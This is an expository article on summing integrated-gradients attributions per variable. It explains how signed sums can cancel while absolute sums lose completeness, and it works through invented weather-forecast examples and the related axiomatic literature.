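# Summing signed or absolute attributions: sign cancellation and the loss of completeness

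## What is added up when a variable gets one importance score?

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each input value a number that represents how much it contributed to that output. The input values are pixels in an image classifier, tokens in a language model, and temperatures, winds and humidities at points all over the globe in a weather model. A weather model has millions of input values, so researchers usually add up the numbers for each variable and report a short ranking for the forecast, such as humidity first, then pressure, then wind. The numbers can be positive or negative. Some researchers keep the signs when they add and others drop them first, and this choice can reverse the ranking.

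### One output, many inputs

Most attribution methods need a function $F$ that turns an input $x$ into a single number. Weather models turn one state of the atmosphere into another, so an analyst has to pick the number to explain. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses one element of the predicted state as that number, and notes that any smooth summary of several elements, such as a mean, would also do. *GeoXplain* (Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues, 2026), a visualisation tool for the Aurora weather model, lets users choose the forecast at one grid point or its average over a box, for instance the humidity about 1,500 metres above sea level around Zurich.

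A variable's importance is always its importance for a particular output, so the choice of output affects the ranking. *DPSformer* (2025), which presents a rainfall model with 27 weather variables, explains the model's average output over all pixels and then over the heavy-rain pixels alone. Humidity high in the atmosphere was more important for the heavy-rain pixels.

Each input value $x_{v,l}$ belongs to a variable $v$, such as humidity, and a location $l$, which can be a grid point, a time step or the position of a token in a text. This notation is close to that of *Calibrating Attribution Proxies for Reward Allocation in Participatory Weather Sensing* (Ballandies, Chiu and Tessone, 2026). What counts as one variable is partly a matter of convention. *GNN-VIEW* (Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues, 2026), a tool for inspecting weather and ocean models, treats a temperature field from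 six hours before the forecast time and the same field from twelve hours before as two separate inputs, and has 166 input fields in total.

### The baseline

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define an attribution as a list of contributions to the prediction $F(x)$ relative to a baseline $x'$, a reference input that represents the absence of whatever is under study. For an image classifier, they use a black image.

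Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, show that attribution needs a baseline even for a linear model, $y = \sum_i w_i x_i$. Relative to a baseline $x'$, input $i$ contributes $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, which changes with $x'$. This reduces to $w_i x_i$ for every input when the baseline is all zeros.

Their main example is a neural network that estimates the global mean temperature, with natural year-to-year variation filtered out, from a map of one year's surface temperatures. For a 2022 map from a climate simulation, the network's output was 15.4 °C. With a baseline of zeros, for which the output is almost 0 °C, the attributions account for 15.4 °C, and most of them are positive. With the average map for 1850–1880 as the baseline, for which the output is 14.1 °C, they account for only 1.3 °C of warming. With the average map for 2070–2100, for which the output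 is 18 °C, they account for −2.6 °C and are negative over most of the globe. Only the baseline changed, so the sign of an attribution can be interpreted only relative to the baseline.

A common baseline for weather forecasts is the climatological mean, the long-term average of each variable. Lucatelli and colleagues use it, so a positive attribution means that an input value raised the forecast relative to the model's output for average weather, and a negative one means that it lowered it. Koprolin and colleagues instead use a spatially smoothed copy of the input, so their attributions concern local detail. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) uses the inputs of an earlier run of the same forecasting system, so its attributions explain why the forecast changed between runs.

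A negative attribution does not mean that a variable makes the forecast worse. If cold air is approaching, a good temperature model should lower its forecast, and the inputs that lead it to do so will get negative attributions.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed the method that most of this literature relies on, integrated gradients (IG). With the index written as a pair, the attribution of variable $v$ at location $l$ is

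$$A_{v,l} = (x_{v,l} - x'_{v,l}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_{v,l}}\, d\alpha .$$

The first factor, $x_{v,l} - x'_{v,l}$, is the difference between this input value and its baseline, for example between today's wind at this point and its long-term average. If the two are equal, the attribution is zero.

The second factor is an average sensitivity. The partial derivative, or gradient, is the rate at which the output changes when this one input value changes slightly and the others stay fixed. The expression $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ describes a straight path from the baseline at $\alpha = 0$ to the actual input at $\alpha = 1$. At $\alpha = 0.5$, every value is halfway between the two. The integral averages the gradient over that path. In practice, a computer approximates this average by taking the mean of the gradient at a finite number of points. Sundararajan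 and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually suffice.

The gradient at the actual input can miss a variable's effect because the model may be flat there. Their example is a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises by 1, but the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero, so a score based on it would give $x$ no credit. Along the path from baseline to input, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by the change in $x$, which is 2, gives 1, the whole rise in the output.

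The formula multiplies a gradient by a change in the input, so every attribution has the unit of the output, whatever the unit of the input. A gradient in degrees per metre per second times a change in metres per second gives degrees, as does a gradient in degrees per pascal times a change in pascals. It therefore makes sense to add attributions and to compare wind with pressure.

An attribution is the product of a variable's anomaly and its average gradient, so it is negative when the two have opposite signs. In an invented example, the wind at one location is 6 m/s stronger than average and the average gradient is +0.5 °C per m/s, perhaps because the wind carries warm air towards the city in the forecast. The attribution is +3.0 °C. At a second location the wind is 5 m/s stronger than average but brings cold air, and the average gradient is −0.5 °C per m/s, so the attribution is −2.5 °C.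 The wind is stronger than average at both locations, but it gets a large positive attribution at one and a large negative one at the other.

Real attributions also have mixed signs. When Koprolin and colleagues explained a humidity forecast for Zurich, temperature received positive attributions southeast of the city and negative ones near Lyon. Sundararajan and colleagues studied a network that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina, and found positive attributions around the edges of lesions and negative ones inside them.

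### Why add them up at all

The alternative to adding up the scores is to look at maps of them, which are large. The weather model in *GraphCast* (2022) uses a 0.25-degree grid of 721 × 1,440 = 1,038,240 points. It has 5 surface variables and 6 atmospheric variables at 37 pressure levels each, so a single weather state contains 235,680,480 values, and IG would give each one a score. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) describes an operational Google model that takes in surface variables at a finer 0.1 degrees, or roughly 6.5 million points per variable. Even the much coarser 1.5-degree model that Lucatelli and colleagues examined has about 4.8 million input values per prediction.

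A map preserves the location and sign of each attribution, but nobody can tell which field mattered most by comparing 166 maps by eye. Higgs and colleagues call some form of aggregation essential for models of operational size.

People also draw conclusions from the resulting rankings. Lucatelli and colleagues looked at a forecast for a point in the path of Hurricane Laura, six hours after it struck the United States coast in August 2020. The model predicted the temperature there well and the rainfall badly. For temperature, the same temperature field six hours earlier dominated the ranking. For rainfall, the ranking was fairly flat. Large-scale fields from higher in the atmosphere ranked highest, moisture and wind barely appeared, and earlier rainfall was not in the top ten. Lucatelli and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that the model was relying on correlations between rain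 and the large-scale circulation.

That reading depends on how they summed the attributions. The map for earlier rainfall was weak and mixed in sign. They added absolute values, so earlier rainfall can't have ranked low because positive and negative attributions cancelled. With a signed sum, a reader who saw only the ranking could not have ruled that out.

### Four sums

For each variable, add up the positive attributions and the sizes of the negative ones separately:

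$$P_v = \sum_l \max(A_{v,l},\, 0), \qquad N_v = \sum_l \max(-A_{v,l},\, 0).$$

$P_v$ is the positive total and $N_v$ the negative total. Both are zero or greater, because $N_v$ measures how much negative attribution there is and leaves off the minus sign. The two usual importance scores are their difference and their sum:

$$S_v = \sum_l A_{v,l} = P_v - N_v, \qquad M_v = \sum_l |A_{v,l}| = P_v + N_v.$$

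$S_v$ is the signed sum and $M_v$ is the absolute sum. Any two of the four numbers determine the other two (for instance, $P_v = (M_v + S_v)/2$), but one alone generally doesn't determine the rest. A signed sum can be negative, so a ranking by importance must use its absolute value, $|S_v|$.

Both scores are in use. Lucatelli and colleagues rank their 166 fields by $M_v$, which they divide by the total over all fields to get a percentage. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, keep the signs. They sum over the features of one node in a graph, such as a molecule, just as a weather study would sum over the locations of one variable. They want the score to show whether a node supports or opposes the model's answer, which an absolute sum can't do. Sundararajan and colleagues had also kept the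 signs when they grouped the attributions for a molecule. Bonded pairs of atoms accounted for 46% of the prediction score, and all other pairs together for −3%.

The two totals can also differ widely outside weather. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) examined 18 language models and found that the contributions against the predicted token came to a median of seven times the net contribution in its favour.

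### A small example

In this example, a model forecasts the temperature in one city from three variables at four locations, with the climatological mean as the baseline. The attributions below are invented and given in °C. The wind values at locations 1 and 3 are the two used in the calculation above.

| Variable | Loc. 1 | Loc. 2 | Loc. 3 | Loc. 4 | $P_v$ | $N_v$ | $S_v$ | $M_v$ | Rank by $S_v$ | Rank by $M_v$ |
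|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | +3.0 | +2.0 | −2.5 | −2.3 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 9.8 | 3 | 1 |
| Pressure | +1.5 | −0.5 | +0.8 | −0.2 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 2 | 2 |
| Humidity | +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.6 | +0.5 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1 | 3 |

Ranking the variables by signed sum gives the order humidity, pressure, wind, and ranking them by absolute sum reverses it. Wind has the four largest attributions in the table, but it ranks last by signed sum because its positive total of 5.0 and its negative total of 4.8 nearly cancel. Humidity never contributes more than 0.6 °C at any location, but its contributions all have the same sign, so its two sums are equal.

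Both rankings are arithmetically correct. "Mostly humidity and pressure" is a fair explanation of why the forecast is warmer than the baseline output, since wind's net contribution is 0.2 °C of the 3.8 °C difference. But that answer would badly mislead someone who wants to know which measurements the forecast depends on, because wind moved it up by 5.0 °C and down by 4.8 °C.

Because the attributions satisfy completeness, the three signed sums $S_v$ add up to 3.8 °C, the difference between the forecast and the baseline output. However, a variable's positive and negative attributions can cancel in $S_v$. The absolute sums $M_v$ prevent this cancellation but lose completeness, since they add up to 14.8 °C, which is not the difference between any two outputs in the example.

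## What does the completeness axiom guarantee?

Completeness is the property that the attributions of all input values add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline:

$$\sum_v \sum_l A_{v,l} = F(x) - F(x').$$

Researchers call completeness an axiom because they require it of an attribution method in advance. Sundararajan and colleagues see it as a check that the method accounts for the whole output. They consider it most useful when people use the output as a number, such as an insurance premium, rather than only to pick the most likely label.

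### Why the attributions add up

To prove completeness for IG, follow the output along the straight path from the baseline to the input. Let $g(\alpha) = F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$, so that $g(0) = F(x')$ and $g(1) = F(x)$. As $\alpha$ grows, every input value moves at once, each at its own constant speed $x_{v,l} - x'_{v,l}$. By the chain rule, the output changes at the rate

$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_{v,l} (x_{v,l} - x'_{v,l})\, \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_{v,l}}.$$

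By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral of $g'$ from 0 to 1 is $g(1) - g(0)$, which is $F(x) - F(x')$. Integrating the right-hand side term by term gives the IG attribution of each input value, so the attributions sum to $F(x) - F(x')$.

In the city forecast, the signed sums total 3.8 °C. If the model forecasts 12.0 °C for average weather, it must forecast 15.8 °C for today's weather. If it forecasts anything else, there is a mistake in the calculation.

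The proof needs $F$ to be reasonably smooth, but neural networks have kinks. Sundararajan and colleagues required only that $F$ be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that this is too weak. Cantor's staircase is continuous and climbs from 0 to 1, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so IG would give an attribution of 0 even though the output changes by 1. Their corrected proof assumes that the output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input, which holds for common networks, and that $F$ is differentiable at almost every point of the path. The second condition can fail for particular inputs. For example, the partial derivatives of $\max(x_1, x_2)$ do not exist where $x_1 = x_2$, which includes the entire straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

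### Other paths have the same total

Nothing in the proof depends on the path being straight. For any smooth path $\gamma$ that starts at $x'$ and ends at $x$, define the attribution of input $i$ as

$$A_i^{\gamma} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\, \gamma_i'(\alpha)\, d\alpha .$$

The same two theorems show that these attributions add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. The individual attributions depend on the path, though. Lerma and Lucas illustrate this with $F = x_1 x_2$, a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). In a plot of $x_2$ against $x_1$, the attribution of $x_1$ is the area below the path and the attribution of $x_2$ is the area above it. The two areas together always fill the unit square.

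| Path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line (IG) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Curve $x_2 = x_1^2$ | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| First $x_1$, then $x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, also satisfies completeness, which game theorists call efficiency. Computing it means switching the inputs from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, recording how much the output changes at each switch, and averaging each input's changes over all possible orders. In each order the changes add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, so the averages do too. The Shapley value agrees with IG for $x_1 x_2$, but the two methods can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). IG attributes the whole change of 1 to $x_1$,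 which is smaller all along the path, while the Shapley value gives each input 1/2.

Completeness generally fails if a method weights some gradients along the path more heavily than others, as *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) explains. The function from the previous section rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, doubling the weight of the first half of the path and ignoring the second half gives an attribution of 2, although the output changes by only 1.

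### What a signed sum means for one variable

Grouping the terms of the proof by variable gives

$$S_v = \int_0^1 \sum_l (x_{v,l} - x'_{v,l})\, \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_{v,l}}\, d\alpha .$$

At each point on the path, the inner sum is the rate at which variable $v$ changes the output as all the variables change together. Accumulated along the path, this rate gives $S_v$, the part of the output change that comes through $v$. Wind's 0.2 °C is its net contribution as the whole atmosphere moves from its average state to today's.

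The signed sums add up to $F(x) - F(x')$ however the analyst groups the inputs into variables, which is not true of absolute sums. But completeness doesn't limit how much cancels inside a signed sum; that would take a stronger axiom. Wind's positive and negative totals could be 500.0 and 499.8 instead of 5.0 and 4.8, and the grand total would still be 3.8.

It is tempting to read $S_v$ as the answer to a different question: how much would the forecast change if wind went back to its average and everything else stayed as it is today? That is the effect of ablating wind, with the baseline as the reference value. The two quantities are equal if the variables do not interact, meaning that the model has the form

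$$F(x) = \sum_v f_v(x_v),$$

where $x_v$ contains the values of variable $v$ at all locations. Each $f_v$ can be as complicated as you like. Wind's attributions then depend only on $f_{\text{wind}}$, and completeness applied to that function gives $S_{\text{wind}} = f_{\text{wind}}(x_{\text{wind}}) - f_{\text{wind}}(x'_{\text{wind}})$. Ablating wind removes exactly this amount from the forecast.

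When inputs interact, an input's attribution can differ from the effect of ablating it. For $F = x_1 x_2$, moving from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the gradient with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, which rises steadily from 0 to 1 along the straight path and averages 1/2. The attribution of $x_1$ is therefore 1/2, and by symmetry so is that of $x_2$. But setting either input back to 0 makes the product 0, so each ablation changes the output by 1, and the two effects add up to 2, twice the actual change. The same would happen in a rainfall model that multiplied moisture by the upward motion of the air. Removing either one would remove all the rain, so ablation would attribute the full amount to each, while IG would divide it between them.

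A feature's attribution can also be larger than the effect of ablating it. For $F = x_1(1 - x_2)$ and the same two points, IG gives $x_1$ an attribution of 1/2 and $x_2$ an attribution of −1/2. Ablating $x_1$ doesn't change the output, which is 0 either way.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025) show in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that IG divides any product of powers among the inputs in proportion to their exponents. In their example, $(x_1 - x'_1)^{100}(x_2 - x'_2)$ with both inputs 2 above their baselines, IG gives 100/101 of the change to $x_1$ and 1/101 to $x_2$, whereas the Shapley value gives half to each. Ablating either input would remove the entire change. Both divisions satisfy completeness, so choosing between them requires another criterion.

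### Checking the sum on a computer

Because a computer averages the gradient at only $m$ points on the path, the sum of the computed attributions usually differs slightly from the exact total. To check the sum, one can run the model on the input and the baseline and compare it with the difference between the two outputs. If the gap is too large, one can repeat the computation with a larger $m$. According to a theorem in *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026), the gap equals the numerical error in the integral of $g'$.

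The sum for $F = x_1 x_2$ can be worked out by hand. Sundararajan and colleagues take gradients at $\alpha = 1/m, 2/m, \dots, 1$, which gives $1 + 1/m$ here instead of the exact value of 1. The sum is 1.25 with 4 steps, 1.05 with 20 and 1.01 with 100. They advise a gap of at most about 5%, and used 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation model because it was highly nonlinear.

Recent studies report small gaps, though the number of steps they need varies a lot:

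- Lucatelli and colleagues use only 4 steps by default in their weather tool, to keep it fast. For the 50 forecasts with the largest errors, the attributions recovered a median of 96% of the output change, but for some targets the gap exceeded 5%. They recommend 8 steps for users with a graphics processor. For Hurricane Laura, 4 steps recovered 99.42% of the change in the temperature forecast and 98.8% for rainfall, against 99.99% with 64 steps. The extra steps hardly altered the rankings.
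- *Chemical Substructure Representations for Hierarchical Learning in Metal-Organic Frameworks* (2026) needed many more steps for a graph network that predicts a property of porous crystals. With 256 steps, 95% of the gaps were at most 3.65%. With 512 steps that figure fell to 0.54%.
- *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) divides an image classifier's output among 16,384 routes through the network. The gap was below 1% of the output change even at the smallest number of steps tested, and the study settled on 64.

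A small gap does not show that each attribution is accurate, because errors can cancel in the sum. For $F = x_1^2 - x_2^2$, again from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the exact attributions are 1 and −1, but a single step at the end of the path gives 2 and −2. Both are twice as large as they should be, yet they sum to 0, which is exactly the output difference. It is safer to also check that the individual scores stop changing as $m$ grows. Lucatelli and colleagues did this by comparing the attributions from $m$ and $2m$ steps, and the image classifier study compared each route's contribution with its value at 512 steps.

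A relative gap divides by $|F(x) - F(x')|$, so it is undefined in that example, where the divisor is zero, and can be misleading when the divisor is small. If a forecast differs from the baseline output by only 0.01 °C, an error of 0.005 °C is a relative gap of 50%, even if the attributions are several degrees and the error hardly matters. Mixed signs make small output differences more likely, because large positive and negative contributions can nearly cancel. Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, avoid the problem on synthetic data by dividing the sum of all samples' absolute gaps by the sum of their absolute output differences. For two biological datasets in which small differences were more common, they report only the absolute gap. The 5% rule can also be too lenient for a single variable. In the city forecast, 5% of 3.8 °C is 0.19 °C, almost as large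 as wind's signed sum of 0.2 °C, so the attributions could pass the check and still leave it unclear whether wind's net contribution was positive.

### What a correct total leaves open

A method that assigned all of $F(x) - F(x')$ to the first input and zero to the rest would be complete, so a correct total does not show that the individual scores are right. In gene data, one gene often regulates another, and IG tends to credit the regulated gene that the model uses most directly. A method by Michiels and colleagues passes part of that credit back to the regulator, using a causal graph that the user supplies. Both methods are complete, yet they rank the genes differently. The causal version can give a non-zero score to an input that the model does not use, if that input influences one the model does use.

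Completeness also holds separately for every baseline. The three baselines in the global temperature example gave three different totals, all of them correct. IG also gives zero attribution to any input value that equals its baseline value. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) notes that with a black image as the baseline, the black pixels of a blackbird get no attribution even if the classifier relies on them. Similarly, if a weather model's baseline is the climatological mean, humidity at exactly its mean gets zero, however much the forecast depends on it.

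A signed sum near zero also does not mean that the model ignores the variable. Suppose a model's only input is $x$, and its output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then falls back to 0 as $x$ goes from 1 to 2. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output is 0 at both points, so completeness requires the attribution to be 0 even though the output depends on $x$. Positive and negative contributions can also cancel when they are summed over many locations or time steps. Mayank, Yogesh and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Novel Precursors for Solar Wind Stream Interaction Regions*, trained a model to detect places where fast solar wind runs into slow wind. Proton density had the largest share of the absolute attributions, 24.3%, but its average signed attribution was negative at several time steps inside these regions. They explain that sharp rises in density pushed the model towards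 a detection and brief dips pushed it away.

A variable can have a large score without being related to what the model predicts. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization*, both IG and Shapley values can give non-zero scores to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the target. A model may use such a variable to subtract noise from another input. The attribution then describes the model fairly, but it would mislead someone who used a weather model's scores to look for causes of the weather.

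### Which axioms single out integrated gradients?

Many methods are complete, so Sundararajan and colleagues argued for IG by adding further axioms. Linearity requires the attributions for a weighted sum of two models to be the same weighted sum of their attributions. A second axiom, often called dummy, requires zero attribution for any input the function does not depend on. Implementation invariance requires equal attributions for networks that compute the same function. They claimed that only path methods satisfy these three axioms and completeness, and that IG is the only path method that treats symmetric inputs alike.

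Both claims were false as stated. The first relied on a theorem about cost sharing, where more demand never lowers the cost and nobody's share is negative. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that a neural network's output can fall as well as rise as an input increases, and that paths that double back also satisfy the axioms. Lerma and Lucas refuted the second claim with a path that is curved except when two inputs have equal baselines and equal values. The symmetry axiom applies only in that case.

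The first claim can be repaired with an axiom called non-decreasing positivity: if the output never falls as inputs move from the baseline towards their actual values, no attribution is negative. With completeness, linearity and dummy, this leaves exactly the averages of path methods whose paths never double back. The Shapley value is one of these averages, so the four axioms still don't single out IG. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that any of the following sets of conditions does, given some technical conditions on the networks:

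- The method uses a single path that never doubles back, treats symmetric inputs alike, and gives the same attributions after a change of units, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius.
- It satisfies completeness, linearity and non-decreasing positivity, is unaffected by a change of units, and gives scores proportional to the inputs whenever the output depends only on their sum and the baseline is zero.
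- It satisfies completeness, linearity and dummy, and gives at least as much attribution per unit of change to an input whose gradient is at least as large everywhere. This comparison must also hold between inputs of different models.
- It divides products of powers in proportion to the exponents, and its attributions for a smooth function are the limit of those for the function's Taylor approximations.

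These theorems justify IG only to someone who accepts the extra conditions. Proportionality, for instance, obviously makes sense for investors in a common fund, but less obviously for wind and pressure. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves think there is probably no single best attribution method.

### Complete scores can fail to predict behaviour

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether a user can tell from an attribution how the model behaves near the current input, such as whether the output would rise or stay the same if an input value went up a little. They prove that for any complete and linear method, no test based on the attribution can be guaranteed to do better than random guessing. In the worst case, the chance of correctly accepting a hypothesis about the model plus the chance of correctly rejecting it is at most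 1, and a coin flip also gives a sum of 1.

Three models with one input feature show why. In each, the baseline is 0, the input is 2, and the output is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. The first model rises to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. The second rises steadily from the baseline to the input. The third rises to 1.5 at $x = 1.5$ and then falls to 1. Completeness forces all three attributions to be 1, but near $x = 2$ the first model is flat, the second is rising and the third is falling. The general proof similarly fixes the model's behaviour near the input and changes the model further away to give the attribution any desired value.

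The theorem assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to allow such changes, as it is for neural networks of reasonable size, and that the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood. It does not apply to linear models, for which attributions identify the behaviour. To test whether this worst-case result matters in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets of tables and images. IG and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, were close to random guessing both at telling whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output and at finding inputs to which the output was sensitive. Plain gradients and other local methods could do better on simple tables, but no method beat guessing by much on images. They advise defining the question first and then answering it by running the model repeatedly with changed inputs.

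Completeness still holds and still has some use despite this theorem. An attribution describes the whole change from the baseline to the input, while the theorem concerns small changes around the input. It does not cover replacing a variable with its baseline value, which is a much larger change. But the theorem does rule out a common reading of the scores, that a positive attribution means a higher input value would raise the output.

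### Is completeness worth wanting?

Some interpretability researchers question the completeness axiom. In an online discussion of IG, one sceptic tentatively said they saw no reason to care about the gradient near the baseline, and suspected that no sensible method could achieve completeness. A defender replied, also tentatively, that completeness keeps attributions properly normalised, and that without some such bound they could hardly be called attributions.

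The reply is right about the scale. In the product example, the ablation effects of 1 and 1 are correct answers to two separate questions, but they cannot both be shares of a total change of 1. A statement such as "humidity accounts for 2.0 of the 3.8 °C" needs scores that add up to the total change. Ranking the variables doesn't require this, because an analyst can multiply any list of scores whose total isn't zero by a constant to make it add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, and the order by absolute size stays the same.

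## When does a signed sum misrank a variable?

In the city example, wind ranks last by signed sum and first by absolute sum because its positive and negative attributions nearly cancel. A short formula gives the amount that cancels and shows when two variables swap ranks.

### How much cancels

For any variable,

$$M_v - |S_v| = 2\min(P_v, N_v).$$

To prove this, suppose $P_v$ is at least as large as $N_v$. Then $|S_v| = P_v - N_v$, and subtracting this from $M_v = P_v + N_v$ leaves $2N_v$. If $N_v$ is larger, then $|S_v| = N_v - P_v$, and the same subtraction leaves $2P_v$. The factor of 2 appears because each cancellation removes one degree of positive and one degree of negative attribution from the signed sum.

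The right-hand side is zero only if $P_v$ or $N_v$ is zero, so nothing is lost to cancellation exactly when all of a variable's non-zero attributions have the same sign. A single small negative attribution among positive ones creates a gap of twice its magnitude.

The cancellation fraction $c_v$ is this loss as a share of the absolute sum:

$$c_v = 1 - \frac{|S_v|}{M_v} = \frac{2\min(P_v, N_v)}{P_v + N_v}.$$

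It ranges from 0 (no cancellation) to 1 (complete cancellation). It is undefined for a variable whose attributions are all zero, because $M_v$ is then zero.

| Variable | $P_v$ | $N_v$ | Lost to cancellation | $c_v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 5.0 | 4.8 | 9.6 | 0.98 |
| Pressure | 2.3 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.47 |
| Humidity | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 |

The fraction $c_v$ depends on the data's spatial resolution. Suppose a coarser model merged locations 1 and 3 into one grid cell and locations 2 and 4 into another, and gave each cell the sum of its two locations' attributions. Wind's attributions would be +0.5 and −0.3 °C. The signed sum would still be 0.2, but the absolute sum would drop from 9.8 to 0.8 and $c_v$ from 0.98 to 0.75. Splitting attributions into finer parts can raise the absolute sum but never lower it.

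*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* measured this effect inside a network that recognises handwritten digits. The study divided each neuron's contribution first among its 128 connections to the next layer, and then among the 16,384 routes from it to the output. It used the ratio $M/|S|$, which equals $1/(1-c)$ and would be 49 for wind, 1.9 for pressure and 1 for humidity. The ratio was roughly three times as large for routes as for connections, although the net contributions were identical. Cancellation fractions from a 0.25-degree and a 1.5-degree weather model are therefore not directly comparable.

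A high cancellation fraction also makes the signed sum sensitive to small errors. If wind's positive total is off by 0.1 °C, an error of 2%, its signed sum changes by half. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found frequent cancellation across prompts when they estimated which components of a language model affect its behaviour. Their "cancellation ratio" is the same formula as $c_v$, with test prompts in place of locations. They warned that cancellation, together with imprecise estimates, could make them overlook components that matter, so they averaged the absolute values of the effects. They did not measure how many oversights this prevented.

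### When the two rankings disagree

By the definition of $c_v$, the size of the signed sum is $|S_v| = M_v(1 - c_v)$. Variable $a$ therefore ranks above variable $b$ by absolute sum but below it by signed sum when

$$M_a > M_b \quad\text{and}\quad M_a(1 - c_a) < M_b(1 - c_b).$$

If $a$ does not cancel completely, both conditions fit on one line:

$$1 < \frac{M_a}{M_b} < \frac{1 - c_b}{1 - c_a}.$$

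The middle term is $a$'s lead in absolute sum. The term on the right compares the share of its absolute sum that each variable keeps. The order reverses if $a$ leads by less than this factor. In the city example, that happens for every pair:

| $a$ and $b$ | Lead in absolute sum | Lead needed to avoid a reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Wind and pressure | 3.3 times | 26 times |
| Wind and humidity | 4.9 times | 49 times |
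| Pressure and humidity | 1.5 times | 1.9 times |

The last pair comes closest to a different result. Pressure would rank above humidity on both measures if its absolute sum were above 3.75 °C instead of 3.0 °C and its cancellation fraction stayed the same.

A signed sum reverses the order of $a$ and $b$ only if $a$ loses a larger share to cancellation than $b$ does. If $c_v$ were 0.98 for all three variables, each signed sum would be 2% of the absolute sum, and the order would stay the same despite the high cancellation. If nothing cancels for $b$, and $a$ has $k$ times its absolute sum, the order reverses once $c_a$ exceeds $1 - 1/k$. This threshold is 0.80 for wind against humidity but only 0.33 for pressure against humidity. Variables with similar absolute sums can therefore change order with fairly modest cancellation.

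### Is the signed ranking wrong?

We can say that a signed sum "misranks" wind only if we have a correct ranking to compare it with. Ablation provides one if the model is simple enough. Suppose the city model has no interactions between variables or between locations, so that the forecast is a sum of separate functions, each with one input value. Each attribution is then exactly the amount by which the forecast would fall if that value were reset to its average.

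The forecast is 15.8 °C. These are the forecasts after replacing some of the inputs with their average values:

| Replaced by the average | Wind | Pressure | Humidity |
|---|---|---|---|
| At all four locations | 15.6 °C | 14.2 °C | 13.8 °C |
| At location 1 only | 12.8 °C | 14.3 °C | 15.3 °C |

The signed ranking puts wind last. This is correct for whole fields, because replacing the entire wind field changes the forecast by 0.2 °C, less than replacing either of the other fields. But the ranking understates how much the forecast depends on the wind at location 1. Replacing the wind at that location alone changes the forecast by 3.0 °C, more than replacing pressure or humidity there, or the entire humidity field.

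In this model, a variable's absolute sum also has an exact meaning. It is the difference between the highest and lowest forecasts an analyst can get by choosing which of the variable's values to replace. For wind, the lowest forecast is 10.8 °C, from replacing the values at locations 1 and 2, and the highest is 20.6 °C, from replacing those at locations 3 and 4, so the absolute sum is 9.8 °C. It is 3.0 °C for pressure and 2.0 °C for humidity.

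Real networks have interactions, so these equalities become approximations at best. The approximations were good in the digit study, which tested a single neuron on 100 combinations of an input digit and an output score. For each combination, the researchers set all routes with positive contributions to their baseline state, then all routes with negative contributions, and then all routes together. The resulting output changes were close to the positive total, the negative total and the signed sum, respectively. These were routes through a small network, so the result doesn't show that the totals would be as accurate for locations in a weather model.

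On images of the digit 3, the same neuron was active but made almost no net contribution to the score for "3", because the positive and negative contributions along the routes leading from it nearly cancelled. Their positive and negative totals were about as large as for the score for "9", where the neuron's net contribution was large.

Even a small absolute sum $M_v$ doesn't prove that the forecast ignores the variable. As *Null importance* (2026) points out, positive and negative gradients can also cancel along the path within a single IG attribution, before the absolute value is taken.

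### Net effect or local dependence?

The two sums answer different questions about a single forecast.

- **Net effect:** how much of the difference between this forecast and the baseline output came through wind? The signed sum answers this, though with interactions the answer can differ from the effect of ablating the variable.
- **Local dependence:** how much does this forecast depend on the wind values at individual locations? The absolute sum answers this as a total over locations. If only the most influential location matters, the largest absolute attribution is a better answer.

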